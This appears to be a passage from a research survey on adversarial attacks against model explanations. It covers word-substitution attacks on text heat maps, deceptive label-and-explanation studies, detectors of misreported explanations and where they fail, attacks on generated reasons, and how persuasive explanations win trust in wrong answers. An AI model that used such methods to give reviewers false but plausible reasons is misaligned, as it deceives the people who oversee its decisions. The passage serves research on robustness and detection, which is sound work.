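These requirements suit someone who wants to get spam or false news past an automatic filter. Recipients never see the model's label, so the text only has to pass the filter and still have its intended effect on them (S1).

A moderator who checks the model's decisions sees the label, so the wrong label must also be plausible for the text, as it must be for photographs of familiar objects.

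A text can often be read in more than one way. "Great, another meeting" can be sincere or sarcastic, and a reader can't hear the tone of voice that would show which. A model could label it "positive" and highlight "great", but a reader would point to that word on either interpretation, so the explanation is ambiguous (A.3) without any effort by the attacker. A review can also praise the acting and criticise the plot, yet a model with only two labels has to assign one.

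The two defensible labels for a text can be opposites, whereas a defensible wrong label for a photograph is usually nearly right. An attacker can therefore reverse the decision on a text and still give the reviewer an answer that makes sense. A mixed text may also give the model only a small lead for one label, like the 0.3 in the example above, so a single replacement may be enough to change the decision.

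The 11% disagreement on unaltered reviews gives a rough idea of how often this happens, but some of it must come from careless answers or missing context. Despite this extra room, the attacker cannot make a change too small to see, as is possible with a pixel, because these attacks replace at least one whole word.

### Moving the highlighted words

Word-importance explanations are heat maps for text, with a score for each word instead of each pixel. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, attacked them with a method called TEF, which looks for the altered text s′ that would

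maximise d(A_f(s′), A_f(s)) subject to f(s′) = f(s)

where s is the original text. The distance d is 0 if the word scores before and after the attack are perfectly correlated, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are reversed. TEF is a black-box attack that needs only the model's outputs and explanations. It first finds the words that affect the explanation most, then tries synonyms for them and keeps those that change the explanation without changing the label.

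The researchers tested TEF on five collections of news articles and reviews, with six types of model and three explanation methods. In every combination, TEF changed the explanations more than random synonyms did. Alterations computed for one model and explanation method also affected others, though less strongly.

Some of the printed examples would not fool a reader. In a film review, "excitement" becomes "arousal" and "power" becomes "wattage". These substitutions leave the label unchanged and reduce the correlation between the word scores to 0.18. The researchers also compiled lists of replacements that work without querying the model, and one replaces both "movie" and "film" with "cinematographic".

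A later attack, TEA, uses a language model to find words that fit the sentence. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) compares TEA with the earlier attack on the short text "press the delete key", which the classifier labels "negative".

| Attack | Altered text | Confidence in "negative" | Correlation of word scores | Similarity of the texts |
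|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | press the delete key | 0.99 | – | – |
| TEF | newspaper the delete key | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| TEA | hit the delete key | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.98 |

"Hit" is an ordinary synonym for "press" here, and no reader would suspect it. Yet the word scores after the change barely correlate with those before it. A correlation over so few words is a crude measure, but the example shows that an effective change can look harmless.

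The researchers score an attack by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the text. This ratio is 30 for "hit" and 1.1 for "newspaper". It favours small changes to the text, but only if the similarity score identifies them correctly. In another example, TEA changes a sports headline from "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" to "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers". The similarity is 0.97, almost the same as for "press" and "hit", even though the headline now states different facts.

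No readers took part in either study. The researchers relied on automatic measures, including the grammar checker LanguageTool. When Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the same checker on their altered texts, it found errors in 17.7% of them, but people who compared altered texts with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

### A false label with words to match

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, asked people to judge labels and highlighted words together. Their model labelled film reviews "positive" or "negative" with 87% accuracy, and a version of Grad-CAM highlighted the words behind each label. They changed what the system reported about the reviews but left the reviews themselves unaltered.

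The researchers recruited 200 people online and showed each of them 25 reviews, each with a label and highlighted words. Some reviews had the model's own label. The others apparently had the opposite label, with the words that Grad-CAM highlights as evidence for that label. (A diagram in the paper defines the deceptive condition differently, but the method description and the printed example both fit this reading.) The false answers were therefore close to supported misclassifications.

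Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the classification was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). After removing people who spent less than five seconds per question or always gave the same answer, the researchers had 140 participants and 3,500 ratings. The average was 3.74 for the model's own labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, given that one set of labels was mostly right and the other mostly wrong.

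Schneider and colleagues conclude that such explanations can deceive people. The result fits, but the highlighted words may not have been the cause. Nobody saw a reversed label without an explanation, so people might have agreed with the label anyway. Five seconds is also too short to read a review of more than a hundred words, like the one the researchers print, so some of the remaining participants may have looked only at the label and the highlights. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants had to choose a label themselves, and they were right about 89% of the unaltered texts, although those texts were shorter.

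A hurried reviewer may well behave like the participants who skimmed. Highlighted words therefore matter most to an attacker when the reviewer relies on them instead of reading the text.

### What a detector can and cannot find

Schneider and colleagues also tried to detect deception automatically. Besides reversing labels, they set the importance of chosen words in the explanations to zero, as a company might to hide its use of gender, or randomly raised and lowered the importance of every word.

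One type of detector learned from examples labeled honest or deceptive. Its accuracy rarely exceeded 60% when the alterations were very slight, compared with 50% for guessing, but rose above 90% once they were large enough. Another type needed no labeled examples. The researchers trained 35 models to imitate the suspect system's decisions, then compared the models' explanations with those the system reported. This method detected even small omissions, but it detected random changes reliably only when they were large.

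They also prove that some deception can't be detected without knowledge of the subject. If a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and gives matching explanations, its answers are consistent, so only someone who knows what a cat looks like can notice the error.

A word whose influence the explanation hides is easier to expose. If two texts differ in only one word and get different labels, that word mattered, even if the explanation gives it no importance. A suspicious moderator can test for this by replacing a word with a synonym and seeing whether the label changes.

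These detectors look for a system that repeatedly misreports its reasons, but an adversarial example may be a single altered text given to an honest system. The comparison with the 35 imitations averages over all inputs, so one such text among thousands would barely affect the result.

### Explanations written as sentences

An explanation in words can be more specific than a heat map. If a map highlights a man's back, the reviewer has to guess what the model detected there, but anyone can check the claim "he is wearing a backpack" against the photograph. This should make some false explanations easier to catch.

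*Black-box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language Explanations* (Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro, 2023) describes attacks on NLX-GPT, a model that names the activity in a photograph and generates a written reason for its answer. One attack aimed to change the activity while keeping the reason similar, which corresponds to A.3 if the reviewer agrees with the original reason. The other aimed to keep the activity and change the reason (A.1).

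The attacks recolour parts of the photograph or apply filters like those in a photo editor. The changes can be large, but the recolouring avoids people, and some filters leave skin and other sensitive areas alone so that the picture still looks natural. The attacker sees only the model's output.

The researchers compared sentences using a similarity score that is about 0.5 for unrelated sentences and 1 for identical ones. "He is standing on a bridge with a backpack on his back" scores 0.97 against a rewording of itself and 0.69 against a sentence about standing in a field with a frisbee. Eleven people rated 90 pairs of explanations, and the researchers used their ratings to set the boundary between similar and different at 0.85.

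They tested the attacks on 1,829 photographs that the model had labelled correctly.

| Alteration | New activity, similar reason | Same activity, new reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random recolouring | 64.6% | 73.8% |
| Filters on the whole picture | 63.1% | 77.5% |
| Filters on selected areas | 51.3% | 67.5% |
| Filters on the whole picture, kept close to the original | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| Filters on selected areas, kept close to the original | 43.5% | 51.8% |

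Requiring the picture to stay close to the original made the attack less successful, by about 8 to 28 percentage points. The altered pictures averaged 0.65 to 0.68 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with about 0.70 for the originals. The eleven people judged only sentences, so nobody checked whether the altered photographs looked suspicious.

The success rates are also weak evidence of whether a reviewer would believe the result. A new reason counts as a success if it differs enough from the old one, even if it mentions a frisbee that is not in the picture. A new activity counts if its wording differs, so a near-synonym could pass under this definition. The attack also did not constrain the heat map that NLX-GPT produces with the sentence, and a reviewer who sees both might notice that they do not match.

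Baia and colleagues left out attacks that change the activity and the reason together, because these resemble existing attacks on image captions. For deceiving a reviewer, this is the most interesting case, since it includes supported misclassification, and one of their side results suggests that it may be easy to achieve. When they used filters to try to change only the activity, the reason also changed in about 66% of the pictures whose activity changed. A model that writes its own reasons may therefore often supply a new justification for the wrong label, even when the attack targets only the label. It is unknown whether the new reasons fitted the new activity or the photograph.

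*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) examines systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in words. It describes one attack that replaces words in the question with synonyms and another that alters the image.

### How far people trust a written explanation

In their experiments on written persuasion, Fan and colleagues had a language model write explanations for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and they varied the explanations in four ways.

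| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | what would change the answer, which features mattered, an analogy or example, step by step, with stated uncertainty, reframing the question, or a plain statement |
| Evidence | citations and statistics, equations and proofs, or none from outside the model |
| Tone | flattering, empathetic or neutral |
| Presentation | with visual emphasis or as plain text |

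Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions, each with an answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on. In about 65% of cases they named the explanation, and in most of the rest they named their own knowledge or their general trust in AI.

| Cases | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, correct answers |
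|---|---|---|
| People relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| People relied on their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

The almost equal trust that the researchers emphasise applies only to the cases in the first row. Over all cases, correct answers scored 0.37 points higher, so people could partly tell them apart. They did this best on easy questions and when they could use their own knowledge. This pattern fits the framework's account of expertise better than almost equal trust does.

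In medicine and business, people trusted wrong answers more than correct ones. The researchers suggest that statistics and an authoritative style are especially persuasive in such subjects. Clinicians have also followed wrong advice. The researchers had discarded the explanations that an automatic judge rated least trustworthy, so the averages apply only to selected explanations. A real attacker could select explanations in the same way.

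The most persuasive combination used step-by-step reasoning, citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, and scored 0.91 points above the correct answers. This ranking is less reliable than the general finding that an expert's style persuades best. The four factors allow 126 combinations, with an average of about 49 ratings of wrong answers for each, so some would score high or low by chance.

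The main comparison is also between wrong answers and correct ones. It doesn't compare persuasive and plain explanations of the same wrong answer, so it doesn't show how much of the trust came from the persuasive style.

Fan and colleagues changed the explanations, not the questions, so their results show what people will accept, but not that a perturbation could produce it. Baia and colleagues obtained new sentences by altering photographs, but they never showed the photographs and answers to reviewers, so their results don't show whether people would accept them. The 2026 attack by Babadi and Karimipour doesn't show this either, since it shifts heat maps and involved no human judges.

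No study from 2026 seems to have joined the two steps, although one may exist. Such a study would need to alter an input so that a model gives a wrong answer and writes its own reasons for it, then show people the altered input, the answer and the reasons together. Some participants should see the wrong answer without the reasons, so that the researchers can tell whether the reasons persuaded anyone. NLX-GPT writes only a short description of the scene. Newer models that write long answers give an attacker more text to manipulate and the reviewer more claims to check.
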